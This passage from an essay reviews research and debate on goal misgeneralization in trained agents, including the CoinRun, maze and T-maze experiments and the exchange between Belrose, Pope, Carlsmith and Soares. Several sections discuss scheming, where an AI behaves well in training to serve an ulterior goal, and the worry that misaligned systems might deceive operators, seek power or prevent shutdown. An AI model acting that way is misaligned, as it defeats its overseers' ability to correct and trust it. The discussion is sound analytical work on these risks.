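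The causes may also overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves targets and estimate whether they can reach them, and reports that correcting false estimates reduces both kinds of failure. An agent has to understand its own abilities to judge a target, and judging targets better also makes it less likely to favour a bad one.

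*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary shortcut learning because it involves shortcut reward functions, not shortcut policies. A shortcut policy is a set of responses, while a shortcut reward function, combined with the ability to pursue it, also determines what the agent does where it has no learned response. This clearly states how "goal" could add information, but the paper's theorems don't establish it. The proof that a nearly optimal policy can pursue the proxy relies only on how little reward a policy can lose in rare levels. The same proof would also apply to a policy that stands still whenever the cheese is away from the corner, which would be a failure of capability.

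*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar result. It proves that training may lead to goal misgeneralization when there is what it calls goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. For example, a model that trains on labels that are always correct could learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and these differ on code designed to mislead the engineer. A defender of the correlation account can accept this result, because "goal" here only distinguishes the policies that training might produce.

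The argument about danger needs more than that. Langosco and colleagues fear that a capable agent can reach worse states than an incompetent one. They also fear that advanced systems with wrong goals might seek power, deceive their operators or prevent a shutdown, because such steps would help with many different goals. Nobody would have rewarded those steps in training, so this second worry depends on the goal account being right that an agent will find new means to its end.

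*Institutional AI* (2026) calls these experiments the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", which shows how much people can read into the word "goal". Langosco and colleagues claimed less. They wrote that other objectives might also explain the behaviour, and that for their purposes it was enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

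Belrose and Pope (2024) defend the opposite view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They attack an argument from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training only because this serves an ulterior goal. According to the argument, very many goals could motivate scheming, while an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

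Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet real networks do learn to add. If training favours some functions over others, we can't tell which one a network will learn by counting them.

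One could reply that counting works for goals even though it fails for behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed treating possibilities as equally likely only when they concern whatever explains everything else. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, and not the other way round, then goals are the right thing to count. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are the fundamental explanation "goal realism", and associate it with a picture of an AI with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot.

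Their alternative is goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and that people may find a goal summarizes them well. Belrose later said that the section on realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant only for readers who still thought some form of counting was valid.

One of several arguments against realism about goals is that a network able to pursue any goal would have to learn a lot that is useless for its present one. The maze network fits this argument, since the edits that redirected it used machinery specific to cheese. But a commenter pointed out that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, and they turned out highly modular.

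An objective inside a system also may not describe what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for $N$ plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a small $N$, the plans depend mostly on the language model. With a huge $N$, the planner finds plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it doesn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers. The example is a good reason not to read too much into an internal score. However, Belrose and Pope predict the endless cleaning by asking which plans would score best, so the internal objective does help to predict behaviour once we know exactly what it measures.

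Belrose and Pope's third argument responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots and concluded that natural selection couldn't settle it. They reply that there is no precise fact to settle, since evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This answer is reasonable where nearly all black dots are flies, but it helps less when someone flicks black pellets at the frog. Moving the coin put the CoinRun agent in an equivalent situation. Whether or not the agent had a precise goal, training had not constrained its behaviour in a situation that mattered.

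Carlsmith replied that explicitly represented goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and can represent how the flight will get them there. An AI that reasoned like this would have a goal in more than a deflationary sense. Carlsmith agreed, though, that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis for AIs that don't reason this way. In a reply to a different commenter, Belrose wrote that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

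In a footnote, Belrose and Pope concede that someone could reduce goals to brain states instead of behaviour. They still think behaviour is more basic, because a goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. That doesn't follow, because changing a thermostat's setting also changes what it would do at some temperature, yet the setting explains when the heating comes on. The footnote does establish, usefully for testing, that the difference between two proposed goals has no practical consequences if they never lead to different behaviour.

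Some people take positions in between. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished forum dialogue, distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal everywhere from one whose goals depend on the context. The maze agent that sometimes pursues the cheese and sometimes the corner resembles the second system, but saying that it learned *the* wrong goal suggests the first.

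### How much training data constrains a goal

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, a reader used CoinRun as evidence against counting arguments. Placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the failures. The reader remarked that this could have failed, because an agent could have learned any of the countless strange rules that fit those levels as well as "get the coin" does. It seems to have learned the intended rule because that rule is simpler.

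Another participant replied that even when weighted by simplicity, unwanted ways to generalize vastly outnumber wanted ones. The first reader asked why that argument doesn't also rule out everything deep learning already does well, such as classifying images or following instructions in a language that the instruction training didn't cover.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected more specifically that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal could see that giving the right answers in training serves that goal. Training data, however varied, would then fail to distinguish between the goals. Byrnes added that this kind of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents. The coin result is therefore evidence about agents whose training shapes their responses directly, but it provides little evidence about an AI that understands its training and plans around it. The result also doesn't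 hold equally for every simple agent, because the corner continued to influence the maze agents across a wide range of training data.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the disagreement to how people describe the space of possibilities. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord's endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing a point along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

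Counting goals has the same problem. If we list the coin and the wall as the objects the CoinRun agent might have learned to seek, the coin has a probability of 1/2. If we add "the end of the level" and "as far right as possible", the probability drops to 1/4, although the agent hasn't changed. The post's author still thinks counting provides some evidence, and partly disagrees with Belrose and Pope. The evidence is weaker when the count has less to do with how training works.

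### What "misgeneralization" may hide

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) accepts talk of goals but objects to the word "misgeneralization". Soares describes two AIs that both seem to make people happy in training. The first pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases, but once it is powerful, it locks people in cells and gives them opiates. The second pursues only other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happen to balance out as pleasant behaviour until its situation changes.

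Soares argues that calling both failures "misgeneralization" hides the fact that they need different solutions. The first AI needs a more accurate concept, whereas the second needs to care about one concept in particular. The word also implies that the AI had the right concept and extended it badly. Humans didn't misgeneralize a concept of genetic fitness when they invented condoms, because their ancestors never had that concept. An AI can also know what we mean by happiness and still pursue something else. Soares fears that people who lump the failures together will overlook this, dismiss them all as a lack of skill, and assume that a smarter AI will know what we mean.

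The agents in the game experiments differ in a similar way. An agent that finds a yellow line by its green channel is like the first AI, because it has one target but identifies it by the wrong feature. The maze agent is more like the second, with the cheese and the corner as separate targets. Training with more colours might fix the line-finding agent, but a better cheese detector wouldn't necessarily stop the maze agent from going to the corner.

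One reader in the discussion did not accept the distinction, seeing only a difference of degree between one wrong goal and a mixture of them. Byrnes defended the term "misgeneralization" on other grounds. He took "generalization" to mean only that an agent gets its updates in some situations and then acts in others, and "mis" to mean that the programmer intended something else. Another reader worried that the word still suggests a naturally correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" instead.

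Another commenter argued that only the behavioural goal misgeneralizes, meaning whatever goal lets us model the system accurately. In training, we could model the CoinRun agent as pursuing the coin, the right-hand side or the reward, and moving the coin rules out the coin as the goal. The commenter compared this to a classifier that seems to recognize huskies until someone shows it a husky without snow. The comparison avoids disputes about inner goals, but for such a classifier, learning the wrong goal is the same thing as following a correlated feature.

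A member of Langosco's team replied that the AI with the opiates isn't a case of goal misgeneralization. If the AI was rewarded for making people happy, and the cells count as making them happy, then it is still doing well on its training objective, and the designers specified the wrong reward. The same person also called the team's definition "flawed in many ways". An agent's inner goal might concern things outside the game that the reward function doesn't cover, and it is unclear what a reward function means beyond the situations it was written for. The second problem hardly arises in CoinRun, where the moved coin still earns 10 points, but it does arise for an agent trained on yellow lines that must choose between a red line and a yellow gem.

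### What a goal would predict beyond a correlation

Approaching something doesn't prove that an agent has it as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argued that even an animal approaching food may not be acting intentionally, and that only controlled experiments can show whether it is. For a trained agent, four kinds of behaviour would be better evidence: finding new routes around new obstacles, getting back on course after a push, using means that never earned a reward, and resisting diversion.

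The maze agent provides the best evidence on new routes. It navigated unfamiliar mazes to the cheese or towards the corner, and it often reached false cheese positions that researchers wrote into its network. But the obstacles were always ordinary maze walls. Nobody appears to have given a misgeneralizing agent a new kind of obstacle, or put the CoinRun agent in a dead end that it can leave only by going left.

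*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) tested whether agents correct themselves after a push. The agents saw a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. They gained 1 point for reaching the right goal, lost 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and lost 0.1 points for each step. The agents could remember the signal. During training, they came to take an upper path after one signal and a lower path after the other, so they could choose the right goal from their location alone.

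The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. An agent whose goal was to match the signal should have crossed back. Instead, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average return over 10 trials dropped, even though the slips only put them on paths that were possible in the original maze.

This result favours the correlation account and extends it. In CoinRun, the level generator put the coin next to the wall. In the T-maze, an agent moving at random would have found no link between its location and the signal. The agents created the link themselves by settling on two routes, an effect that Suau and colleagues call policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites several other studies that report evidence of this effect. Varied levels alone may therefore not be enough if an agent always crosses them in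 the same way. A defender of the goal account can still say that each path activates its own goal, but then the goal depends on a feature, the agent's location.

No documented case of goal misgeneralization has tested whether an agent will use means that never earned it reward. Keys and Chests comes closest, but picking up keys had regularly led to reward in training. The tree-cutting agent became more careful only after it had cut everything down and experienced the consequences. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives an example from chess. If a program has never turned a pawn into a knight, which is rarely a good move, we have no reason to expect that move from its past habits. But if we assume the program is trying to win, we can predict that it will make the move whenever it is the best one. To test this in a maze, researchers could let an agent learn, without any reward, that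 a switch opens a door, and then put the door across the only path to the corner.

The evidence that agents resist diversion is stronger outside the misgeneralization cases than within them. The Sokoban network tended to resist edits that would have left a box stuck, but it was pursuing the intended objective. The agent with the misleading companion kept following it through repeated penalties. This could be persistence, but an agent that ignores penalties would do the same. In Keys and Chests, pictures of keys in the inventory sometimes diverted the agent from the remaining chests for the rest of an episode.

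### Could any result count against either account?

Belrose and Pope say that goal realism leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation". Their criticism is fair if someone claims that a network has a wrong goal but won't say which. Bellot and colleagues treat the question quantitatively, using a medical AI that must choose between two treatments for a new group of patients. They calculate how far the AI's past behaviour limits its preference gap, the amount by which it expects the second treatment to do better than the first. The gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and we can rule out the AI choosing the first treatment only if the gap must be above zero.

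| What we know about the AI's goal | Lowest possible preference gap |
|---|---|
| It is exactly the intended one | −0.4 |
| It is a proxy that indicates health at least 90% of the time when the intended measure does | −0.64 |
| Nothing about how it relates to the intended one | −1 |

In the last row, we have learned nothing from the observations. Even in the first row, we can't rule out the first treatment without knowing the AI's beliefs.

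A claim that an agent learned a particular goal can also be impossible to refute if its defender may revise the goal after every surprise, since adding another condition can always make the goal more specific. For example, "reach the end of the level" became "get as far right as possible" when the CoinRun agent ran through the wall. In some situations, any behavior fits the goal. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so even wandering at random is optimal for a mouse with that goal.

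The correlation account is equally free in its choice of features. The direction of the first step on the shortest path to the corner is a property of the picture, and a channel late in the maze network responds to something like it. If that property counts as a feature, the correlation account predicts every detour the agent makes, but only because the feature includes the goal. The account can be wrong about the detours if only simpler features count, such as colours and positions.

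An explanation's freedom to fit different results matters more than whether it refers to goals or features. Suppose we predict whether an agent turns left or right from ten yes-or-no features. If a rule may use only one feature, there are 20 rules, and on average fewer than one in a thousand would match ten random results. But if a rule may give a separate answer for each combination of features, there are $2^{1024}$ rules, and at least one will fit any results, provided each test uses a different combination.

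A goal account can be just as strict. There are about $2^{79}$ ways to rank 24 objects, but $2^{276}$ possible patterns of choices across the 276 pairs. Only about one pattern in $2^{197}$ fits a ranking exactly, so the choices of Brown and Young's agents could easily have matched no ranking. Instead, rankings fitted to some of their choices predicted most of the others.

Specific versions of both accounts have failed. The permeable-wall test refuted the idea that the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the wall and stay there. The colour-channel explanation implied that agents trained on a red line would choose a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly.
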